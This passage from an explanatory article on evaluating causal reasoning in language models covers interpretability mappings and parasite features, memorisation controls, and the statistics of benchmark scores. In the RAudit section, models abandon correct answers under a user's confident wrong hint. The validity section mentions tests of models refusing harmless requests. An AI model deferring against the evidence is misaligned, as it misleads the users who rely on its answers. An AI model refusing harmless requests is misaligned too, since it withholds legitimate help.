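- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.
- The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, this is possible because a swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The mapping has to translate this combination back into an internal state, but nothing restricts which one, so it can be a state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

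Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible, non-linear mapping, swaps were 100% accurate even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. When the mapping was limited to a rotation, accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only after full training.

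The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. On the task of comparing two pairs, even the flexible mapping's accuracy stayed at about 50% for one of the three algorithms tried. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names.

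Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under *any* such mapping, because the mapping lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think a contrived mapping lacks explanatory value, because an explanation should predict how the system will behave in new cases. If a child compares shapes and faces by the algorithm above, we would expect her to be able to compare arrows too, and the same variable should represent whether two arrows match. They also compare the theorem to Richens and Everitt's proof about robust agents, which likewise establishes that a structure exists but not how the agent stores it.

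Following this reply, a tester can fit the mapping on some kinds of input and test it on others. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which linear mappings helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency. The random network is equally useful as a control, because if a mapping does as well on random weights as on the trained model, its success is no evidence about what the model learned.

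Sutter and colleagues suggest limiting the mapping to linear functions if there is good reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. But researchers often want to find out whether it does, and some networks are known to store variables in other ways.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that even linear mappings can pass the test for the wrong reason. Suppose part of a language model's state consists of two numbers. The first is the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The second controls the verb, which is plural if the number is above zero. This second number is −0.5 for both "man" and "woman", because both are singular.

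A researcher proposes an absurd algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs. She uses a mapping whose coordinates are the sum and the difference of the two numbers, and swaps the sum:

| | Gender | Verb number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" (base) | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "Woman" (source) | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Man" after the swap | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

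The verb becomes plural, as the algorithm predicts, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb's form. The mapping has combined a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature. They found one for this algorithm in Pythia-1b, an open language model, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

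The other algorithm was more plausible. An interpretability benchmark had proposed that language models add as people do, carrying a one from the units to the tens when adding numbers such as 27 and 64. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rotations had failed to find a variable for the carried one. The slightly more flexible mapping found a candidate, and swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. Yet removing the two dimensions that the mapping relied on reduced the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The same "carry" signal could also be made to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which is hard to explain if the model uses it to carry.

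The removal test isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter and colleagues therefore also mapped what the model does at each point of the two-dimensional space. For subject-verb agreement in number, which is a genuine feature, ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces their own output. For the parasites, the direction that separates the inputs is perpendicular to the one that changes the output.

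Testing on new inputs protects less well against a parasite than against a mapping that has memorised names. Both halves of a parasite are real regularities in the network, so the swaps can also succeed on new sentences or sums of the same kind, as they did in these experiments.

### How far the methods had come by late 2026

By then, researchers had become more careful about interpreting high swap accuracy. An average of 90% could come from a network that follows the algorithm on most inputs and does something else on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a check that swaps the variable between every pair of inputs in a sample, then looks for groups of inputs within which at least 98% of the swaps work. Asiaee gives a statistical method for evaluating claims that a network follows an algorithm, which stays valid when testers look at results as they come in and use them to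 choose later swaps.

Researchers have not yet agreed on a test that could confirm that a network uses a proposed algorithm. Sutter and colleagues consider success under swaps necessary but not sufficient. A failed search doesn't rule out the algorithm either, since the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer or used too simple a mapping. The evidence would be most convincing if swaps were accurate under a simple mapping, worked on different kinds of input, and failed on a random network, and if the network lost the ability when the researcher removed the variable.

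Few people can gather this evidence for the most capable models, because swapping activations requires access to a model's internal state and the inductive bias probe requires repeated fine-tuning. In these studies, researchers tested only small networks built for the purpose and open language models such as Pythia and Llama, so the results don't establish what the leading commercial models compute.

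## Ruling out memorised answers and weighing the results

Testers who can't look inside a model have to judge it by its answers, but it may have memorised a correct answer from its training data instead of working it out.

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave language models the names of two variables from a well-known public dataset, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. The models were highly accurate, but the researchers also found signs that the models had memorised the dataset. A model could have memorised the dataset and also have learned from other text that altitude affects temperature, so the test can't show which of these produced the answers.

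Models have done worse on newer material. *ACCESS* (2025) has 1,494 cause-and-effect pairs, which one test mixes with 1,000 random pairs, and it describes the accuracy of four language models as fairly humble. All four were small or cheap, so the low scores may not be due to a lack of memorised answers.

### Asking a model to recite the test

One of Kıcıman's co-authors, Amit Sharma, later helped design a direct check for memorisation. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave a model part of the information about published causal graphs (diagrams of which variables affect which) and asked for the rest.

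Given only the dataset's name, the model listed the variables of two graphs, Alarm and Child, perfectly (an F1 score of 1). This is strong evidence of memorisation, because nobody could work out a dataset's variables from the word "Alarm". The model also found every link in three small graphs when given only the names of the graph and its variables. This is weaker evidence, because general knowledge, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, is enough to get some of those links right.

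The researchers then collected four graphs published after the models' training data ended. A language-model method that had scored 0.93 on an old graph called Asia scored 0.54 on a new one about Alzheimer's disease. The score probably fell partly because the new graph was harder. The five experts who drew it disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any link that two of them accepted, so a well-informed doctor might not score 0.93 either. A standard algorithm that uses data instead of names gives some idea of the difficulty. The language model's lead over this algorithm was much smaller on the Alzheimer's graph than on Asia, which suggests that familiarity with Asia had helped.

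Memorisation varies between models and datasets, so the check has to use the model under test. According to *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), gpt-5-nano reproduced the Asia graph almost perfectly. It reproduced only two of the 15 links in another graph and none in a third, and it returned an empty list for Alarm.

*DMCD* (2026) presents a method in which a language model helps to draw causal graphs. To check for memorisation, the paper tested whether the model could complete distinctive sentences from the benchmark papers and identify each one from its list of variables. It found no evidence that memorised graphs explained the model's performance. But a model that can't recite a dataset may still have learned from it, just as people often recognise an answer they couldn't have recited. *DMCD* also concluded that the model relied on the meaning of the variable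 descriptions, which is different from inferring causes from data.

### Similar words, opposite answers

A tester can instead write questions that a memorised answer would get wrong. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of similar questions about the same three events. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during monsoon season (no), and the second is whether monsoon season will cause an increase in both (yes). One question from each pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set. Half of the pairs have a different causal structure and reversed answers, so the form of a question doesn't reveal its answer.

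The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, in three ways and tested it on 1,000 questions for each type of causal structure. In a chain, the first event affects the third through the second, and in a collider, the first two both affect the third.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these questions | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Answers only | 52% | 64% | 66% |
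| Answers with written reasons | 89% | 69% | 86% |
| Reasons gradually dropped from training | 90% | 76% | 85% |

The model trained only on answers scored 52% to 66%, almost the same as before training, which suggests that it learned little. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was matching the wording of questions, but a model that copied each answer from the similar training question would get nearly every test question wrong.

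The high scores in the lower rows are also hard to interpret. The written reason for the first umbrella question is that no causal path runs from sales to jams and that adjusting for the season removes the connection between them. This nearly answers the second question, so training on reasons gave the model information about the test items that training on answers left out. The model still had to apply that information to a new question, which takes more than repeating an answer, but it didn't have to discover the causal structure itself. The results also come from only one small model, which limits how far they can be generalised.

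The researchers also put irrelevant text before the reasons in the training examples. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on full written reasons and 9 points for the model whose training gradually removed them. They take this as a sign that the first model depended more on wording, although the extra text may have made its training less effective.

### Same causes, different words

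In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) kept the causal structure but replaced familiar names with placeholders such as X1 and X2. A model that works from the structure should do equally well on both versions.

Their main source was CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that supply the probabilities needed to answer them. In one item, 76% of patients assigned a drug treatment have low cholesterol, compared with 71% of those not assigned it. Only 8% of the assigned patients have a sister, compared with 48% of the others. The item asks whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. If assignment is an instrument, like the late deliveries in the hospital example, we divide the 5-point rise in low cholesterol by the 40-point fall in having a sister. The effect is −0.125, so the answer is no. But a model could also answer no because it already knows that sisters don't affect cholesterol,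 so this item is poor at distinguishing causal reasoning from prior knowledge.

Yu and Zhou tested 14 models on CLadder's questions about interventions and on two sets of common-sense questions, CRASS and e-CARE. The table shows average accuracy. The small-model averages in the last two columns exclude one model that gave the same answer to every question.

| | CLadder | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
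| Five small models, original words | 62% | 75% | 68% |
| Five small models, placeholders | 54% | 48% | 57% |
| Nine large models, original words | 64% | 92% | 81% |
| Nine large models, placeholders | 58% | 62% | 63% |

We can learn little about causal reasoning from the lower scores on CRASS and e-CARE, because Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in those questions, which removed information needed to answer them by common sense. For example, nobody can predict what happens when X1 drops X2 without knowing whether X2 is a wine glass or a pillow.

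CLadder gives a fairer comparison, because its questions contain the numbers. The fall there was largest on familiar subjects, at 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for smoking, which suggests that the models relied partly on what they had learned in training. However, the replacement also damaged some questions. The cholesterol question became "Will X3 a sister increase the chance of low X2?", which is ungrammatical and still mentions the sister. In another, freckles are labelled X3 in the data and X2 in the question.

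Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar can't be the main cause, because accuracy hardly changed when they made the same replacements in questions that already used made-up words. But on those questions two of the five small models gave the same answer at least 92% of the time, and the other three scored close to chance, so accuracy could not have fallen much.

They also report that accuracy fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. These combinations aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions and several came from the same families. We therefore can't rely on the odds for independent combinations, which would produce this result by chance less than once in 20 billion times. A safer conclusion is that the fall on CLadder was real for most of these models, but its size is uncertain. The fall was smaller, at 3 points, for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before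 answering.

### Controls for a new test

These studies suggest four controls, which can be applied to the hospital example.

| Control | What the tester does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | Calls the drug and the disease by made-up words, and rewrites each sentence so that it still reads properly | The change may remove facts that the question depends on |
| Reversed structure | Keeps the familiar names but changes the equations so that the usual answer is wrong | The model may reject the premise instead of failing to follow it |
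| Unpublished results | Asks about trials first reported after the model's training data ended | Older trials of similar drugs may give the answer away |
| No data | Asks the same questions without the patient records | The model may decline to guess |

Invented names and reversed structures work best as tests when they are combined. A tester can write each item in four versions, with familiar or invented names and with the usual or the reversed structure. A model that works from the equations should do about equally well on all four. A model that recites what it knows should do well with familiar names and the usual structure, score near chance when the names are invented, and score below chance when the names are familiar and the structure is reversed. A score below chance is useful because general confusion wouldn't produce it.

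The run without data shows how many items a model can get right from prior knowledge alone. The tester needs that figure to judge how much evidence a good score provides.

### How much a score is worth

Suppose a tester has 20 discriminating items. She expects a causal reasoner to get each one right with probability 0.8, since even a good reasoner makes slips, and an associational predictor to do so with probability 0.3. The model gets 14 right. If the items are independent, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, is

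(0.8 / 0.3)¹⁴ × (0.2 / 0.7)⁶ ≈ 500

This favours the causal reasoner by about 500 to 1. To get the odds that the model is one, we multiply this ratio by the odds we gave before seeing the results. Someone who had thought an associational predictor 100 times as likely should now think the causal reasoner about 5 times as likely.

Now suppose that the items, or close relatives of them, are on the internet, and that a model which had memorised them would get each one right with probability 0.75:

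(0.8 / 0.75)¹⁴ × (0.2 / 0.25)⁶ ≈ 0.65

The same 14 correct answers now slightly favour the memoriser. The figure of 500 is correct for the two hypotheses it compares, but a third explains the result better than either.

Severe testing leads to the same conclusion. If the pass mark is 12, a causal reasoner passes 99% of the time, a memoriser 96% and an associational predictor 0.5%. A pass is therefore strong evidence against the associational predictor but almost none against the memoriser. Mayo distinguishes claims that are well tested from claims that are highly probable. We may have good reasons to think that a recent model reasons causally, but passing this test would not make that claim well tested, because a memoriser would pass almost as often as a causal reasoner.

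The tester would need about 440 items of the same kind for an 80% chance of telling a 0.8 chance of a correct answer from a 0.75 chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If she rewrites the items so that memorised answers are usually wrong, and the memoriser's chance falls from 0.75 to 0.3, then 20 items are enough.

Items that both rivals are equally likely to answer correctly do not change the ratio, however many there are. If each would get an item right with probability 0.9, a correct answer multiplies the ratio by 0.9 / 0.9, which is 1. Two hundred such items would leave the ratio at 500 but make the overall score misleading. A model that got 180 of them right would score 194 out of 220, or 88%, while the associational predictor's expected score would be 85%. Testers should therefore report the score on discriminating items separately.

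The ratio is also fragile. Each answer that changes from right to wrong divides it by about 9, so two mistakes in the answer key could reduce it from 500 to 6. If the 20 items were really five questions in four nearly identical versions each, 70% correct would give a ratio of only about 5.

The tester has to set the values 0.8, 0.3 and 0.75 before she sees the score, preferably by testing working examples of the rivals on the items. She can build an associational predictor from the same records and estimate the memoriser's success from the run without data. The figure for a causal reasoner is harder to justify, but she could estimate it by testing people who know the method, or a program that has the true equations and makes realistic errors.

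Severity is harder to judge in more complicated tests because there can be more than one way to rank outcomes from less to more extreme, as the data scientist Corey Yanofsky points out in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019). If a test scores both predictions and explanations, for example, it isn't obvious whether 14 for predictions and 6 for explanations is a better result than 12 and 9. The tester also has to choose a rule for ranking these results in advance.

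### Sampling error and related items

A model's score depends partly on which items are in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set, because the aim is to measure the skill, not performance on those particular questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n).

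GPT-6 Astra's pass rate of 43% on ACED comes from 54 artificial systems, so it has a standard error of 6.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 56%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 380 systems.

The formula is unreliable for small tests and extreme scores. It gives a model that gets 20 out of 20 a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, intervals from the usual formula contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%.

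Related items cause larger errors, and they are common in causal tests because a program can produce hundreds of questions from one causal graph. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school arithmetic problems generated from templates. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

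With m items from each source, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. For the arithmetic problems ρ was about 0.74, so ten per template multiplied the variance by 7.7. The 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was typically only 0.037, and 40 tasks from two projects were still worth about 26 random ones. A tester can estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier models' results.

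A researcher can't always estimate the uncertainty in a score from the test itself. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, a standard method that resamples whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score, since there was only one project to resample. If the budget allows 200 questions, one question on each of 200 causal graphs is better than 20 questions on each of ten graphs.

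Repeated runs on the same item are also related, so running a model three times on 54 systems doesn't produce 162 independent results. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies these corrections to language-model test results.

When another language model grades the answers, it may make the same errors on every item. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they did not account for the choice of judge model and the phrasing of its instructions. Adding items makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that the judge may have shifted.

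### Comparing models and running many tests

Suppose one model passes on 23 of 54 systems and another passes on 17. If different testers had tested the models on different systems, the 95% interval for the 11-point difference would run from −7 to 29 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

When both models face the same systems, the tester can ignore those where they agree. If the second model passed only systems that the first also passed, all six disagreements favour the first, and a split that one-sided, in either direction, would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If they disagreed on 24 systems and split them 15 to 9, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 31% of the time. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a tester should publish the result for every system. Pairing improves precision because the same questions tend to be hard for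 different models, and Miller calls this gain "free".

Even paired comparisons need many items to detect small differences. In Miller's example, about 969 questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, under plausible assumptions about how much scores vary. A tester who finds no significant difference between familiar and invented names on 50 items has therefore learned very little about whether the names matter.

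Running many tests creates the opposite risk. If names made no difference to any of 20 models and the tester checked each one separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%, assuming independent tests. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value here must be below 0.0025. This makes real effects harder to detect, so it helps to choose a few main comparisons in advance.

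### When a failure has another cause

A model can reason correctly and still lose marks because of its answer's format. In one of their prompts, Yu and Zhou told models to work through four steps and then answer yes or no. The five small models gave no readable answer in 15% to 70% of cases. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so the models' average accuracy on the original questions was 31%, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

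Errors like this can reverse a conclusion. With the probabilities used earlier, 10 correct answers out of 20 favour the associational predictor by about 15 to 1. But suppose format problems spoil 30% of any model's answers at random. The causal reasoner's chance of a correct answer then falls from 0.8 to 0.56, and the associational predictor's falls from 0.3 to 0.21. The same 10 correct answers now favour the causal reasoner by about 50 to 1.

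*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) advises testing such skills separately and allowing retries. For a causal test, that could mean asking very easy questions in the same format. If a model often fails these, its failures on hard questions are weak evidence about causal reasoning.

A model's score can also depend on whether it is given worked examples. With five examples, Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models Yu and Zhou tested, got 72% of the placeholder questions right, more than the 64% it had scored on the original wording without examples. It could evidently do more with placeholders than its first result suggested.

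A model may also find the right answer and then abandon it. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave older models arithmetic problems with a confident but wrong hint from the user. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.2%, then rose to 96.6% after a second model, which didn't have the correct answers, criticised Llama's reasoning. So Llama could solve most of the problems it had missed. Models abandoned correct answers more often on causal questions (30.1%) than on arithmetic (2.1%). But the pressure took a different form in the two tests, so causal content may not explain the gap.

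Models sometimes fail an item because the test is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 programming problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified that a strong model had repeatedly failed. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, including tests that rejected working solutions. The rate is probably lower for the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked problems that the model had failed, but those are also the problems that someone would cite as evidence of a model's limits. Before concluding that a model doesn't grasp a mechanism, a tester should have somebody solve the items it failed.

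### Whether the test measures causal reasoning at all

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call a test *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to, and they check this partly by comparing its scores with those from other tests. The scores should agree closely with those from tests of the same ability and less closely with those from tests of other abilities.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. Two benchmarks labelled "causal reasoning" could therefore agree mainly because both are multiple-choice.

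The method can detect real distinctions, since it clearly separated tests of whether models refuse harmful requests from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. But Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability. If some models are better at everything, their rankings will agree across tests of different skills, so the results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same.

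Matched items avoid some of this problem. A generally stronger model should do better on both the familiar and the reversed version of a question, so the difference between its two scores is a better measure of memorisation than either score alone. This works only if the questions aren't so easy that a model gets them all right or so hard that it has to guess.

Few benchmarks come with this kind of evidence. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about half gave evidence of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly treat a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), most capabilities are theoretical properties, which nobody can measure directly, so a score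 supports a claim about a capability only if the theory linking the two has been tested.

Causal tests have an advantage here because an SCM specifies the right answer for every intervention, but it doesn't specify how far success on one system should carry over to another. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) notes that severe tests, as Mayo describes them, support only local claims tied to a particular kind of experiment. Some of her critics object that such claims don't easily add up to a general theory, because the chance that every test favours the theory shrinks as the number of tests grows. If a causal reasoner had a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it would have only about a 60% chance of passing them all. A tester who required a perfect record would therefore reject about four in ten models that have the ability.
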